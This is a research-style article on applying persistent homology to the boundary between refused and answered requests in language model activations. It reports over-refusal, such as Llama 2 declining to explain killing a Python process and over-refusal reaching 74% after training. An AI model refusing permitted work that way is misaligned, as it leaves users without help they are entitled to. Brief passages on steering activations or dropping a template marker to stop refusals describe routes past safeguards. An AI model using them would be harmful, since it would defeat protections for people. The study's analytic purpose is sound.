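# Topological Data Analysis of Refusal Boundaries in Language Models

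## Refusal, activations and the meaning of a refusal boundary

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, which researchers call refusal. A user who wants a bread recipe gets one, while a user who wants help poisoning a neighbour usually gets an apology and no help. The numbers a model computes on the way to its reply, which make up its internal state, differ between refusing and answering. Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of data, such as these states, by features like separate pieces and loops. The refusal boundary is the surface between the internal states that would lead a model to refuse and those that would lead it to answer. Many studies that use the phrase measure something close to that surface rather than the surface itself.

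### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers score it

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good replies or rewarding it for producing them. Models learn to refuse at this later stage. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully with safe requests and refuse all others outright. They show the weakness of this binary approach with two prompts that asked the company's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one whose wording hinted at harm.

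For GPT-5, the company changed the training examples to show three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The reward became the product r = h · s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets zero reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal with good alternatives can get a fairly high reward. Because the general answer falls between the two earlier outcomes, answering and refusing, a researcher studying the refusal boundary has to decide which side it belongs to.

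Studies also have to label the replies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a single match as a refusal. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it cannot detect whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful, so they added a second score from a model trained to detect harmful content. Other studies use a refusal classifier or a general language model as judge. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that grades the severity of refusal on five levels, from a direct answer through hedged help and plain refusal to a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests.

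In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two judge models to label the replies of 21 openly downloadable models. The judges' rates of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request, correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. The disagreements on harmful compliance clustered in replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety preface. We would expect mixed replies like these near a refusal boundary, so the labels that a boundary study most depends on are probably the least reliable.

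Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests, without a system prompt, and an over-refusal rate of 0% on sensitive but benign ones. The first figure counts safe redirections as successes, and some of the failures were replies that declined the explicit request and then continued into related detail, so it is not a refusal rate. Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that block some requests in the public product. A block by one of those classifiers is not evidence about the model's activations.

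### From a prompt to an activation

A model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, often several thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, x_i^(l) is the vector of token i at the start of layer l, and each layer updates it in two steps:

x̃_i^(l) = x_i^(l) + Attn(x_1^(l), …, x_i^(l))

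x_i^(l+1) = x̃_i^(l) + MLP(x̃_i^(l))

The attention step (Attn) adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The second step (MLP, a small neural network) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. An activation is the vector x_i^(l) of token i at layer l.

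A prompt of 50 tokens in a model of 32 layers therefore yields 1,600 activations, and researchers must choose which to study. Most use those at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can carry information from the entire prompt. The model also computes the first token of its reply from this position. The last token is rarely a word the user typed, because chat software wraps the user's text in a template of fixed markers, the last of which comes just before the reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) treats the activation at that point as the model's "decision state". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines activations on both sides of the markers. In presenting that work, Zhao and colleagues noted that a model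 may stop refusing a prompt when the closing marker is removed.

The choice of layer also matters, because a striking shape in an early layer may well reflect wording or topic rather than refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares three forms of prompt across 108 matched sets. The forms were already separable at layer 1, but the link with refusal became strong only in later layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a multilingual model. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9, but the change that accompanied refusal kept growing, from a magnitude of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

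In models that write out their reasoning before replying, the last token of the prompt may come too early to capture whether the model will refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied four such models and found that refusal was harder to separate from general capabilities than in ordinary chat models.

### Cloud, region and boundary

For a fixed layer and token position, let p(h) be the probability that the model refuses when its activation there is h. Three different objects have similar names in this setting.

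- The refusal point cloud is the finite set of activations h_1, …, h_n that the researcher recorded on prompts the model refused.
- The refusal region is the set of all activations with p(h) > ½, including those that no prompt has ever produced.
- The refusal boundary is the surface where the refusal region meets the region of compliance, roughly where p(h) = ½.

Recording a model's activations on a set of prompts gives the cloud, but learning about the region requires inserting chosen activations into the model and continuing the computation from there. The result holds only for the prompt used, because later layers also draw on the activations of earlier tokens.

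Suppose the refused prompts in a study concern either weapons or fraud, and their activations form two clumps with empty space between them. The refusal region may be a single piece if the model would refuse at every activation in the gap, but the clumps belong to separate pieces if a band of activations where the model would answer completely separates them. Persistent homology records the distance scales at which pieces and loops appear and disappear in the cloud of recorded activations. Because that cloud is identical in both cases, persistent homology alone cannot distinguish them.

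Locating a refusal boundary requires activations from both refused and answered prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a "safety decision boundary" where the activations of harmful prompts meet those of benign ones, and reports that benign prompts near this boundary are especially prone to over-refusal. The safety decision boundary would coincide with the refusal boundary only if the model refused every harmful prompt and no benign ones, so over-refusals are evidence that the two differ.

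One can also define a region in the space of prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) defines Ω as the set of all political prompts and H as the subset that a deployment should refuse, such as requests for targeted manipulation. The trained model refuses each prompt x with probability B(x), which should be high on H and low elsewhere. Text has no geometric surface, so the paper represents the boundary with pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in intent.

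Their results show how a refusal region can extend beyond its intended boundary. In one training run, refusal of the targeted political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, while over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming wording, rose from 2% to 74%. Adding paired prompts to the training data cut refusals on the harmless side of held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals on the harmful side fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. These figures measure behaviour, so they don't show what happened to the shape of the region inside the model.

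### Harmful is not the same as refused

Whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model refused it are easy to confuse. Together, these two properties sort prompts into four groups.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | Intended refusal | Harmful compliance |
| **Harmless prompt** | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

A well-known example of the lower left cell is asking how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

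An invented example shows why the cells matter. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and the second is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The average activation is (1, 0.9) for harmful prompts and (0, 0.1) for harmless ones, so their difference is (1, 0.8), which reflects harmfulness more than refusal. A rule that used only the first coordinate would match the model's behaviour on 180 of the 200 prompts, even though that coordinate is related to refusal only through its correlation with harm.

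Sorting prompts by behaviour still mixes harmfulness with refusal. The refused prompts average (0.9, 1) and the answered ones (0.1, 0), a difference of (0.8, 1), because most refused prompts are also harmful. Only a comparison within one row of the table, such as refused harmful prompts against answered harmful prompts, isolates refusal and gives a difference of (0, 1).

In the same example, counting clumps of prompts can give the wrong number of pieces for the refusal region. The region is a single half-plane, made up of every point whose second coordinate exceeds ½, but the refused prompts form two clumps, at (1, 1) and (0, 1). The harmful prompts also form two clumps, at (1, 1) and (1, 0), but the model answered every prompt in the clump at (1, 0).

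Real models resemble this picture more than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues collected prompts for all four cells and recorded activations at two positions. Activations for harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to those for refused harmful prompts at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to those for answered harmless prompts at the last token of the whole prompt. The grouping therefore followed harmfulness at the first position and behaviour at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model.

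Studies differ widely in which prompts they compare. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction, then tested this vector by adding or removing activity along it, which changed how often the model refused. *EmoRSS* (2026) contrasts refused with answered requests. Joad and colleagues tested their interventions separately on refused harmful, answered harmful, refused harmless and answered harmless prompts, with 50 in each group. But they selected refusal-related features by comparing only refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. In the invented example, that comparison gives (1, 1), an even mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

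Part of the difficulty is that a model may refuse few or no harmless prompts, or answer few or no harmful ones. On the OR-Bench test, Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.12% over-refusal and 0.30% harmful compliance for Llama 3 8B, and 0.26% and 29.71% for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, so each model supplies examples of one kind but few of the other. Researchers can use attacks to get more answered harmful prompts, but the attack text then becomes another difference between the groups.

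### Refusing and abstaining

A model may also decline because it lacks a sound basis for an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this epistemic abstention and separates it from safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe. Epistemic abstention covers cases where evidence is missing, a problem has no solution or a question rests on a false premise. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When they shifted its activations towards abstention, it replied that there was no record of such a person. When they shifted them towards safety refusal, it said only that it could not provide the information.

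Abstention and safety refusal still overlap inside the model. Shifting activations away from abstention made three models answer between 72% and 100% of harmful test prompts that they would otherwise have declined. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) links separate directions to different stated reasons for declining. Joad and colleagues also found that safety refusals grouped apart from replies to incomplete questions or to requests beyond a model's abilities. A point cloud that pools all of these could split into separate clusters for reasons unrelated to safety. Phrase matching makes such pooling easy because it catches "I'm unable to" whether or not the reason is safety.

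### What topology could find out

The number of disconnected pieces in the refusal region matters for training. If there are several, training on examples from one may do little for the others, and developers would need examples from each. An isolated pocket of over-refusal would also appear as an extra piece. Behavioural evidence on whether the region is connected is ambiguous. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse only harmful political prompts, its unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, which suggests one connected region. But over-refusal reached 74% in the same run, so the model may have refused more of everything.

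A hole could be a pocket of compliance surrounded by refusal. Tests that sampled the surroundings would find only refusals, while an attack that landed inside would succeed. The shape needed to enclose a pocket depends on the number of dimensions. A ring encloses a disc in a plane, but in three dimensions a thread can pass through the ring, so enclosing a space takes a hollow shell. Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, so a loop in a point cloud does not establish that a pocket exists.

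If p(h) varies continuously, the refusal region has as many dimensions as the activation space, and the boundary normally has one fewer. The more informative number is the intrinsic dimension of the cloud, which is how many coordinates are needed to describe it locally. If that number is small, a few measurements might suffice to monitor refusal. The intrinsic dimension also limits what a study can claim about pieces and holes, because higher-dimensional shapes take more points to sample. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty, while a typical refusal dataset has hundreds or thousands.

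## How persistent homology measures shape, and how it can mislead

A point cloud is a set of separate points. Persistent homology gives it a shape by joining points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, and repeats this for every possible distance. It outputs a list of the pieces, loops and cavities that appear and disappear as the distance grows. The procedure is the same for eight points on paper and for thousands of activations, but some properties that are harmless on paper cause serious errors in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

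### From points to a barcode

The method needs only a distance between each pair of points. For activations, the points are usually the last-token vectors of many prompts at one layer, and the distance is usually Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared differences between coordinates). Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) made both choices in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, and Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed them in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. The computation then has three steps.

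1. Choose a scale ε and draw an edge between any two points whose distance is at most ε.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever all three of its edges are present, a solid tetrahedron wherever all six are, and so on for larger groups.
3. Raise ε from zero, and note the scale at which each piece, loop or cavity appears and the scale at which it disappears.

The object built in the first two steps is the Vietoris–Rips complex. For a cloud X with distance d, it contains every non-empty group of points that all lie within ε of one another:

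VR_ε(X) = {σ ⊆ X : d(x, y) ≤ ε for all x, y in σ}

As ε rises, the complex gains edges and triangles and never loses any. Each feature therefore has a birth, the scale where it first appears, and a death, the scale where it merges into another feature or fills in. The barcode has one bar for each feature, running from birth to death.

Bars are listed separately by type. H0 lists connected pieces. Every point starts as its own piece at scale 0, and one bar ends each time an edge joins two pieces, so a cloud of n distinct points has n − 1 finite H0 bars and one that never ends. H1 lists loops, which are closed paths of edges that triangles have not yet filled. H2 lists cavities enclosed by a surface of triangles. A cavity needs at least six points, such as the points one unit from the origin in both directions along three perpendicular axes. Neighbouring points are √2 apart and opposite points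 are 2 apart, so eight triangles form a hollow octahedron at scale √2 and the inside fills at scale 2, giving an H2 bar from √2 to 2.

The Betti numbers β0, β1 and β2 count the pieces, loops and cavities at a chosen scale. Each equals the number of bars in that dimension that cross the scale. A statement such as "the cloud has two pieces" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

Some authors instead grow a ball around each point and record the radius at which two balls touch. That radius is half the distance between the points, so every number in the barcode is half as large. Comparing published values requires checking which convention each study used.

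### Two squares, worked by hand

Take two squares with sides of length 1 and a gap of 9 between them. The left square has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the right square has corners (10, 0), (11, 0), (11, 1) and (10, 1).

| Scale ε | Pieces (β0) | Loops (β1) | What the complex looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 8 | 0 | eight separate points |
| from 1 to just under √2 | 2 | 2 | two hollow squares |
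| from √2 to just under 9 | 2 | 0 | two filled squares |
| from 9 to just under √82 | 1 | 1 | two filled squares joined by two parallel edges |
| √82 and above | 1 | 0 | one piece without holes |

At scale 1 the sides of both squares appear and form two loops. Eight pieces become two, so six H0 bars end. The diagonals of the squares appear at √2 ≈ 1.41, triangles fill both squares, and the two loops end. Nothing else changes until scale 9, where two edges connect the facing corners. One edge joins the squares, which ends the last finite H0 bar. The other closes a loop around the 9-by-1 rectangle between them. This loop lasts only until the rectangle's diagonals appear at √82 ≈ 9.06.

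Six finite H0 bars thus end at 1 and one ends at 9, while H1 has two bars from 1 to √2 and one from 9 to √82. The long gap between 1 and 9 reflects the two clusters. The brief third loop arises from how the corners line up, and most analysts would dismiss it as noise.

Doubling every coordinate makes every bar twice as long. The H0 bars now end at 2 and 18, the two loops run from 2 to 2√2, and the third runs from 18 to 2√82. There are still two hollow squares, so longer bars alone are not evidence that the topology has changed. The ratio of death to birth stays the same, at about 1.41 for the two squares and 1.006 for the thin rectangle.

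### The spanning tree inside H0

The H0 bars can be described more simply using a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by going through all pairs of points from closest to farthest and keeping an edge only if it joins two pieces that are not yet connected. Each edge it keeps ends one H0 bar. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *TIPS*, a study of how models represent ambiguous or unanswerable questions, that the finite H0 death scales are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree.

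In the two-squares example, the tree has six edges of length 1 and one of length 9, so the mean length is 15/7 ≈ 2.14. If the gap grows from 9 to 90, the mean rises to 96/7 ≈ 13.7, although there are still two clusters. The mean H0 death therefore measures how far apart the points lie. A higher mean in one group of activations indicates a more spread-out cloud. To learn about separate pieces, researchers would have to examine the few longest bars or use a clustering method such as Mapper.

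The mean death also depends on the number of points. In a regular grid that fills a unit cube in d dimensions, n points have a spacing of about n^(−1/d), so quadrupling the number of points in a plane halves the mean death. Comparisons between refused and answered prompts therefore need clouds with the same number of points. H1 adds information because, as Jiang and colleagues note, the tree's edge lengths do not determine which loops form.

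### Reducing a barcode to a few numbers

Barcodes vary in length, which makes them awkward inputs for statistical methods. Fay and colleagues reduce each one to 41 numbers, including the count of bars and the mean, spread and quartiles of their births, deaths and lengths. One of these numbers, persistence entropy, measures how evenly length is distributed among the bars. If bar i has length ℓ_i, then

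E = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i = ℓ_i / Σ_j ℓ_j

Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco (2016), in *Separating Topological Noise from Features using Persistent Entropy*, give the range of persistent entropy for n bars as 0 to ln n, with the maximum when all bars are equally long. The seven finite H0 bars of the two squares have an entropy of 1.39, against a maximum of ln 7 ≈ 1.95. Doubling the coordinates leaves the entropy unchanged because each bar's share p_i of the total length stays the same. But widening the gap between the squares to 90 lowers the entropy to 0.35, because one bar's share is now 94%. So entropy can drop when one group of points moves away from the rest, even if no piece or loop is gained or lost.

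The maximum depends on n, so two entropies are comparable only if the barcodes have similar numbers of bars. Jiang and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the count to correct for this. Even then, very different barcodes can have the same value. *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (2018) shows a pair that agree in both entropy and Betti numbers at every scale. In a simple case, one barcode has bars from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3, and the other has bars from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Their entropies match because both have bars of lengths 1 and 2, and their Betti numbers match because both have one feature at every scale from 0 to 3.

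### Stability, and what noise does in high dimension

Researchers often justify persistent homology by its stability, which David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer proved in the 2000s. The theorem uses the bottleneck distance between two barcodes. A matching pairs each bar with a bar in the other barcode or, if none fits, with a bar of length zero at its own midpoint. The bottleneck distance is the largest shift in any endpoint under the matching that makes this shift smallest. For Vietoris–Rips complexes, if no distance between two points changes by more than δ, the bottleneck distance is at most δ.

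Suppose every corner of the two squares moves by up to 0.1. Distances then change by at most 0.2, so no endpoint has to shift by more than 0.2. Cancelling either square's loop would require shifting its endpoints by half the loop's length, or 0.207, so both loops must survive. The thin rectangle's loop has a length of only 0.055 and may vanish.

The guarantee weakens as the number of coordinates grows. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate move a point by about 0.14 in a plane but by about 6.4 in 4,096 dimensions. The theorem still holds, but a bound that large allows almost any change in the barcode.

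A unit square shows how noise in high dimensions can hide a loop. If the square lies in 4,096 dimensions and every coordinate of every corner receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.25, the squared distance between two corners grows on average by 2 × 4,096 × 0.25² = 512. The sides now measure about √513 ≈ 22.65 and the diagonals about √514 ≈ 22.67. The expected length of the loop's bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.02, while chance shifts each distance by about 0.25, more than ten times the length of the bar.

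Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, measured this loss. They sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1, placed them in spaces of 2 to 50 dimensions, and added noise to every coordinate. Their detection score was the difference in length between the two longest loop bars, divided by the length of the longest. With noise of 0.25 per coordinate, Euclidean persistent homology found no persistent loop in about 30 or more dimensions. In two dimensions, noise instead shortened the loop's bar by pushing a few points into the middle of the circle. Removing outliers would help in that case, but not when all distances have become similar.

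Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. They show that, for a fixed number of points, the observed Vietoris–Rips barcode gets further and further from the true one as the number of noisy dimensions grows without limit. Loop bars move to ever larger scales while their lengths stay bounded.

Activations have no measurement error of this kind, since a model computes essentially the same vector each time it is given the same prompt. Instead, variation unrelated to refusal, such as differences in topic, length and phrasing, acts as noise. The proofs assume that noise is spread evenly over all coordinates, but this variation is uneven, so the damage may be smaller than 4,096 dimensions would suggest. How much smaller depends on how many directions the variation lies along.

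### Proposed repairs

Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised principal component analysis, which projects the cloud onto a few directions of greatest variance and rescales the coordinates along them. They prove that the error stays bounded as the dimension grows, but it need not shrink to zero. They also show that noise still dominates the retained directions. Damrich and colleagues object that users must know the number of true dimensions in advance and rarely do, and they report that the method performed worse than their own.

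That approach connects each point to its k nearest neighbours and replaces Euclidean distance with a measure of how easily a random walk travels between points on the resulting graph. Diffusion distance compares where walks from two starting points are likely to be after t steps. Effective resistance uses H_ij, the average number of steps a walk needs to get from i to j. Its basic form is (H_ij + H_ji) / vol(G), where vol(G) is twice the number of edges, and Damrich and colleagues add a correction for large graphs. A single stray edge across the middle of a circle creates a shortcut that distorts shortest-path distances, but a random walk seldom takes it.

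Effective resistance and diffusion distance both recovered the noisy circle in 50 dimensions. They also beat the alternatives on most of the other synthetic shapes and on six single-cell gene-activity datasets, where the expected number of loops is known from biology. On a torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did poorly until the sample was denser. The researchers have no proof that the approach works in general, and they mention neural-network activations only as a possible application. They tested for loops and cavities but not for separate pieces. Effective resistance requires a connected graph, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a refusal region has several parts.

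### Large coordinates and growing layers

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so the most variable coordinates have the most influence. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate contributes about 71% of the average squared distance between two points, and the barcode mostly describes gaps between points along it.

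Some coordinates of language model activations take extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers of models with such extremes, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. A large value that is the same for every prompt does not affect the Euclidean distance between activations, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the most extreme values occur at a single token position and barely change with the input, so they need not affect a cloud of last-token activations. Other coordinates may still affect it. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found outlier dimensions in the last layer of the models it studied, where these fixed extremes were absent. Measuring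 the angle between vectors instead may not solve the problem, because *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) points out that a few high-variance dimensions can dominate cosine similarity too.

Overall scale also changes with depth. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, recorded activations from seven models on prompts about time spans from one day to 500 years, so their data concern neither refusal nor harm. Average activation length grew between 5-fold and 192-fold from the first layer to the last, and the total length of all bars also grew in the late layers. After they divided by the average activation length, the total instead peaked between 10% and 25% of the way through the network and fell almost to zero by the end. They concluded that the late growth was an artefact of scale. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary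 Supervision* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity for network weights, where normalising changed how layers and training conditions compared.

Normalising can also change which points group together. A common choice is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is about 5.02 horizontally and 0.5 vertically for the two squares. This shrinks the gap between the squares from 9 to 1.79 and stretches their vertical sides from 1 to 2. The last two pieces to merge are then the top and bottom rows of four points each, instead of the left and right squares. A finding about separate pieces of a refusal point cloud is therefore more convincing if it holds under several reasonable scalings.

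### Too few points, and too many to compute

A connected shape can look disconnected in a small sample. If a line of length 1 has a point at each end and nine more placed at random between them, the ten gaps average 0.1, but the largest is about 0.29 on average. The longest H0 bar is then nearly three times the mean, which a reader could mistake for a division between two clusters. Uneven density within one cloud has the same effect, and prompt datasets usually cover some topics much more densely than others.

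More points would help, but they make the Vietoris–Rips complex enormous, since n points can form up to 2^n − 1 groups. Studies limit the group size, but finding loops still requires triangles, and 4,096 points have about 11 billion possible triangles. Finding cavities requires tetrahedra, of which there are about 12 trillion. Many studies therefore stop at loops (H1), which alone cannot reveal an enclosed pocket of compliance in three or more dimensions.

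Researchers therefore compute barcodes on random subsamples. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 160 activations from each cloud of 250. Any two of these share about 102 points on average, so they are far from independent. When the team treated the subsamples as independent observations, the results looked much more significant than they were. Their main comparisons average the results from all 64 subsamples into one value per cloud.

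### Null models

A random cloud with no structure still produces a barcode. Malhotra and colleagues sampled points from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, matching their activations in number and dimension. The cloud had about 238 loops and an H0 entropy of about 5.07. With 160 points there are 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159 ≈ 5.07. The random cloud reached this maximum because the distances between its points were so similar. The fine-tuned models' entropies were also close to this value. A high H0 entropy alone is therefore not a sign of rich structure.

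A null model makes this comparison systematic by generating the barcodes expected without the structure in question. Even stable bars need this comparison, because a bar can survive small movements of the points and still be due to chance. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) also distinguishes stability from significance.

Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, offer a null model that needs no simulation. For each loop or cavity they take the ratio π of death to birth, which does not depend on scale. In a Vietoris–Rips barcode they then compute

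ℓ = ln ln π − L − 0.577

where L is the average of ln ln π over all the bars of that type. They conjecture that for random clouds with many points, ℓ follows one fixed distribution, whatever process generated the points. Simulations, image patches and audio recordings fit the prediction, but there is no proof. Under this distribution, the chance that a noise bar reaches at least ℓ is exp(−e^ℓ).

For example, suppose a barcode has 238 loops and L = −3. A loop that lasts until 1.5 times its birth scale has a p-value of about 0.01, but among 238 loops, two or three that long would be expected by chance. After a standard correction for the number of tests, a loop would have to last until about 2.1 times its birth scale to be significant at the 5% level. The test also does not cover H0, so it cannot determine how many pieces a cloud has.

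Another option is to shuffle the data. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying networks of neurons, shuffles each neuron's values separately and repeats the analysis. This keeps each neuron's distribution of values but destroys the coordination between neurons. With S shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(S + 1), or about 0.02 for 50 shuffles. The equivalent for activations is to shuffle each coordinate across prompts, which preserves any extreme coordinates. But this also removes the ordinary correlations that are common in activations, so nearly any real cloud would differ from the shuffled one. A random cloud with the same correlations as the activations would be a stricter test for loops.

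Comparing two groups requires a different null hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) uses the hypothesis that both sets of barcodes come from the same distribution. For refusal, a researcher could shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" among prompts and recompute the difference between the two groups' barcodes each time. Shuffling only among harmful prompts would keep harmfulness from producing the difference. Running the same test on a simple measure of spread, such as the average distance between points, would show whether the barcodes add anything.

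A statistical test can also show less when there are few independent repetitions. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, networks trained on correct labels had more H1 persistence than networks trained on random labels in all five paired runs. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and correcting for several comparisons raised it to 0.4375. Studies that train or fine-tune only a few models have the same limit, no matter how many activations they record from each model.

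### Holes in the data and holes in the region

A loop in a refusal point cloud can survive rescaling and be far more persistent than any loop in the null models without showing a pocket of compliance. Its middle may be empty because nobody wrote prompts whose activations fall there, because no text produces such activations, or because the model answers the prompts that do. Only answered prompts in the middle would be evidence of a pocket of compliance, and a cloud of refused prompts excludes them.

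Missing prompts are often the most likely explanation. People compile refusal datasets by category, so a collection may have hundreds of requests about weapons and fraud but none that combine the two. A random sample of all possible prompts would lessen this problem, but such a sample is hard to define. *Extending Hypothesis Testing with Persistence Homology to Three or More Groups* (2016) notes that without random sampling, a permutation test supports conclusions only about the sampled clouds. A significant result would then show that two datasets differ in shape, but not whether the refusal regions they came from also differ.

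Researchers can investigate a hole by writing prompts meant to land in it and checking whether the model refuses, or by inserting activations from the hole directly into the model. Methods that use both labels, such as the labelled Čech complex, at least account for answered prompts.

It is just as easy to miss holes that exist. The two-squares cloud has no edges below scale 1, so it could not reveal a gap much narrower than that. Likewise, a refusal point cloud with widely spaced activations may have no significant loops or cavities even if the refusal region contains many small pockets where the model complies.

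## What mathematical theory allows a refusal region to look like

A cloud of recorded activations can miss real holes and show false ones, so it helps to know which shapes are possible. The layers after the recorded activations determine which activations lead to refusal, and therefore the shape of the refusal region. Mathematicians have proved which shapes some kinds of layer can and cannot produce.

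### One threshold, and several

In the simplest account of refusal, a language model refuses at activation h when w · h > b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a threshold. The refusal region is then a half-space, everything on one side of a flat surface. The line segment between any two points in a half-space stays inside it, so the region is convex and therefore a single piece without loops or cavities.

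Even here, many directions control refusal, because moving an activation along any direction v with w · v > 0 raises the sum and eventually causes a refusal. Finding a concept cone, a set of directions that control refusal, is therefore not evidence of a more complicated region.

Combining thresholds allows other shapes.

| The model refuses when | Refusal region | Region of compliance |
|---|---|---|
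| one sum passes its threshold | half-space | half-space |
| all of several sums pass | convex | may surround the refusal region |
| any of several sums passes | may surround the region of compliance | convex |
| one sum is too high or too low | two pieces | slab between them |
| one sum lies between two values | slab | two pieces |

Suppose a model refuses when either a weapons score or a fraud score passes its threshold, and each condition defines a half-space. If their boundaries are not parallel, the half-spaces overlap, so the refusal region is one connected piece. Separate pieces require a different kind of rule, such as a two-sided threshold or alternatives that each demand several conditions at once.

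If a model refuses whenever any of several linear thresholds is crossed, three thresholds in a plane can surround a triangle of compliance. In 4,096 dimensions, the same three leave a prism of compliance that extends without end in the other 4,094 dimensions, so the refusal region has a loop around the prism but does not enclose it. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) uses the fact that enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries. Under this refusal rule, a sealed pocket of compliance would therefore take at least 4,097 thresholds.

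A linear probe can perfectly separate refused from answered prompts even if the refusal region is not a half-space. In d dimensions, a flat surface can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially aligned. A probe on 4,096 coordinates can therefore fit arbitrary labels on 4,097 prompts. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence, but only about the parts of the space where prompts fall.

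After the last layer, the architecture sets the thresholds. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, note that a network chooses class j when that class has the highest score, and that each comparison with another class's score defines a half-space. The region for class j is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex. In a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token, the classes are the possible next tokens. If refusals can open with either "I" or "Sorry", the activations that start a refusal form a union of two convex regions, which may or may not touch.

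### The same rule at two layers

Earlier layers can bend the input space, so a half-space in one layer may correspond to a very different shape in the layer before. A toy network shows how. It has inputs x and y and four hidden units, each of which applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t):

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), a₃ = ReLU(y), a₄ = ReLU(−y)

At most one unit of each pair is positive, so a₁ + a₂ = |x| and a₃ + a₄ = |y|. The network refuses when a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ > 1. In the four-dimensional hidden layer, this rule defines a half-space, which is connected and has no holes.

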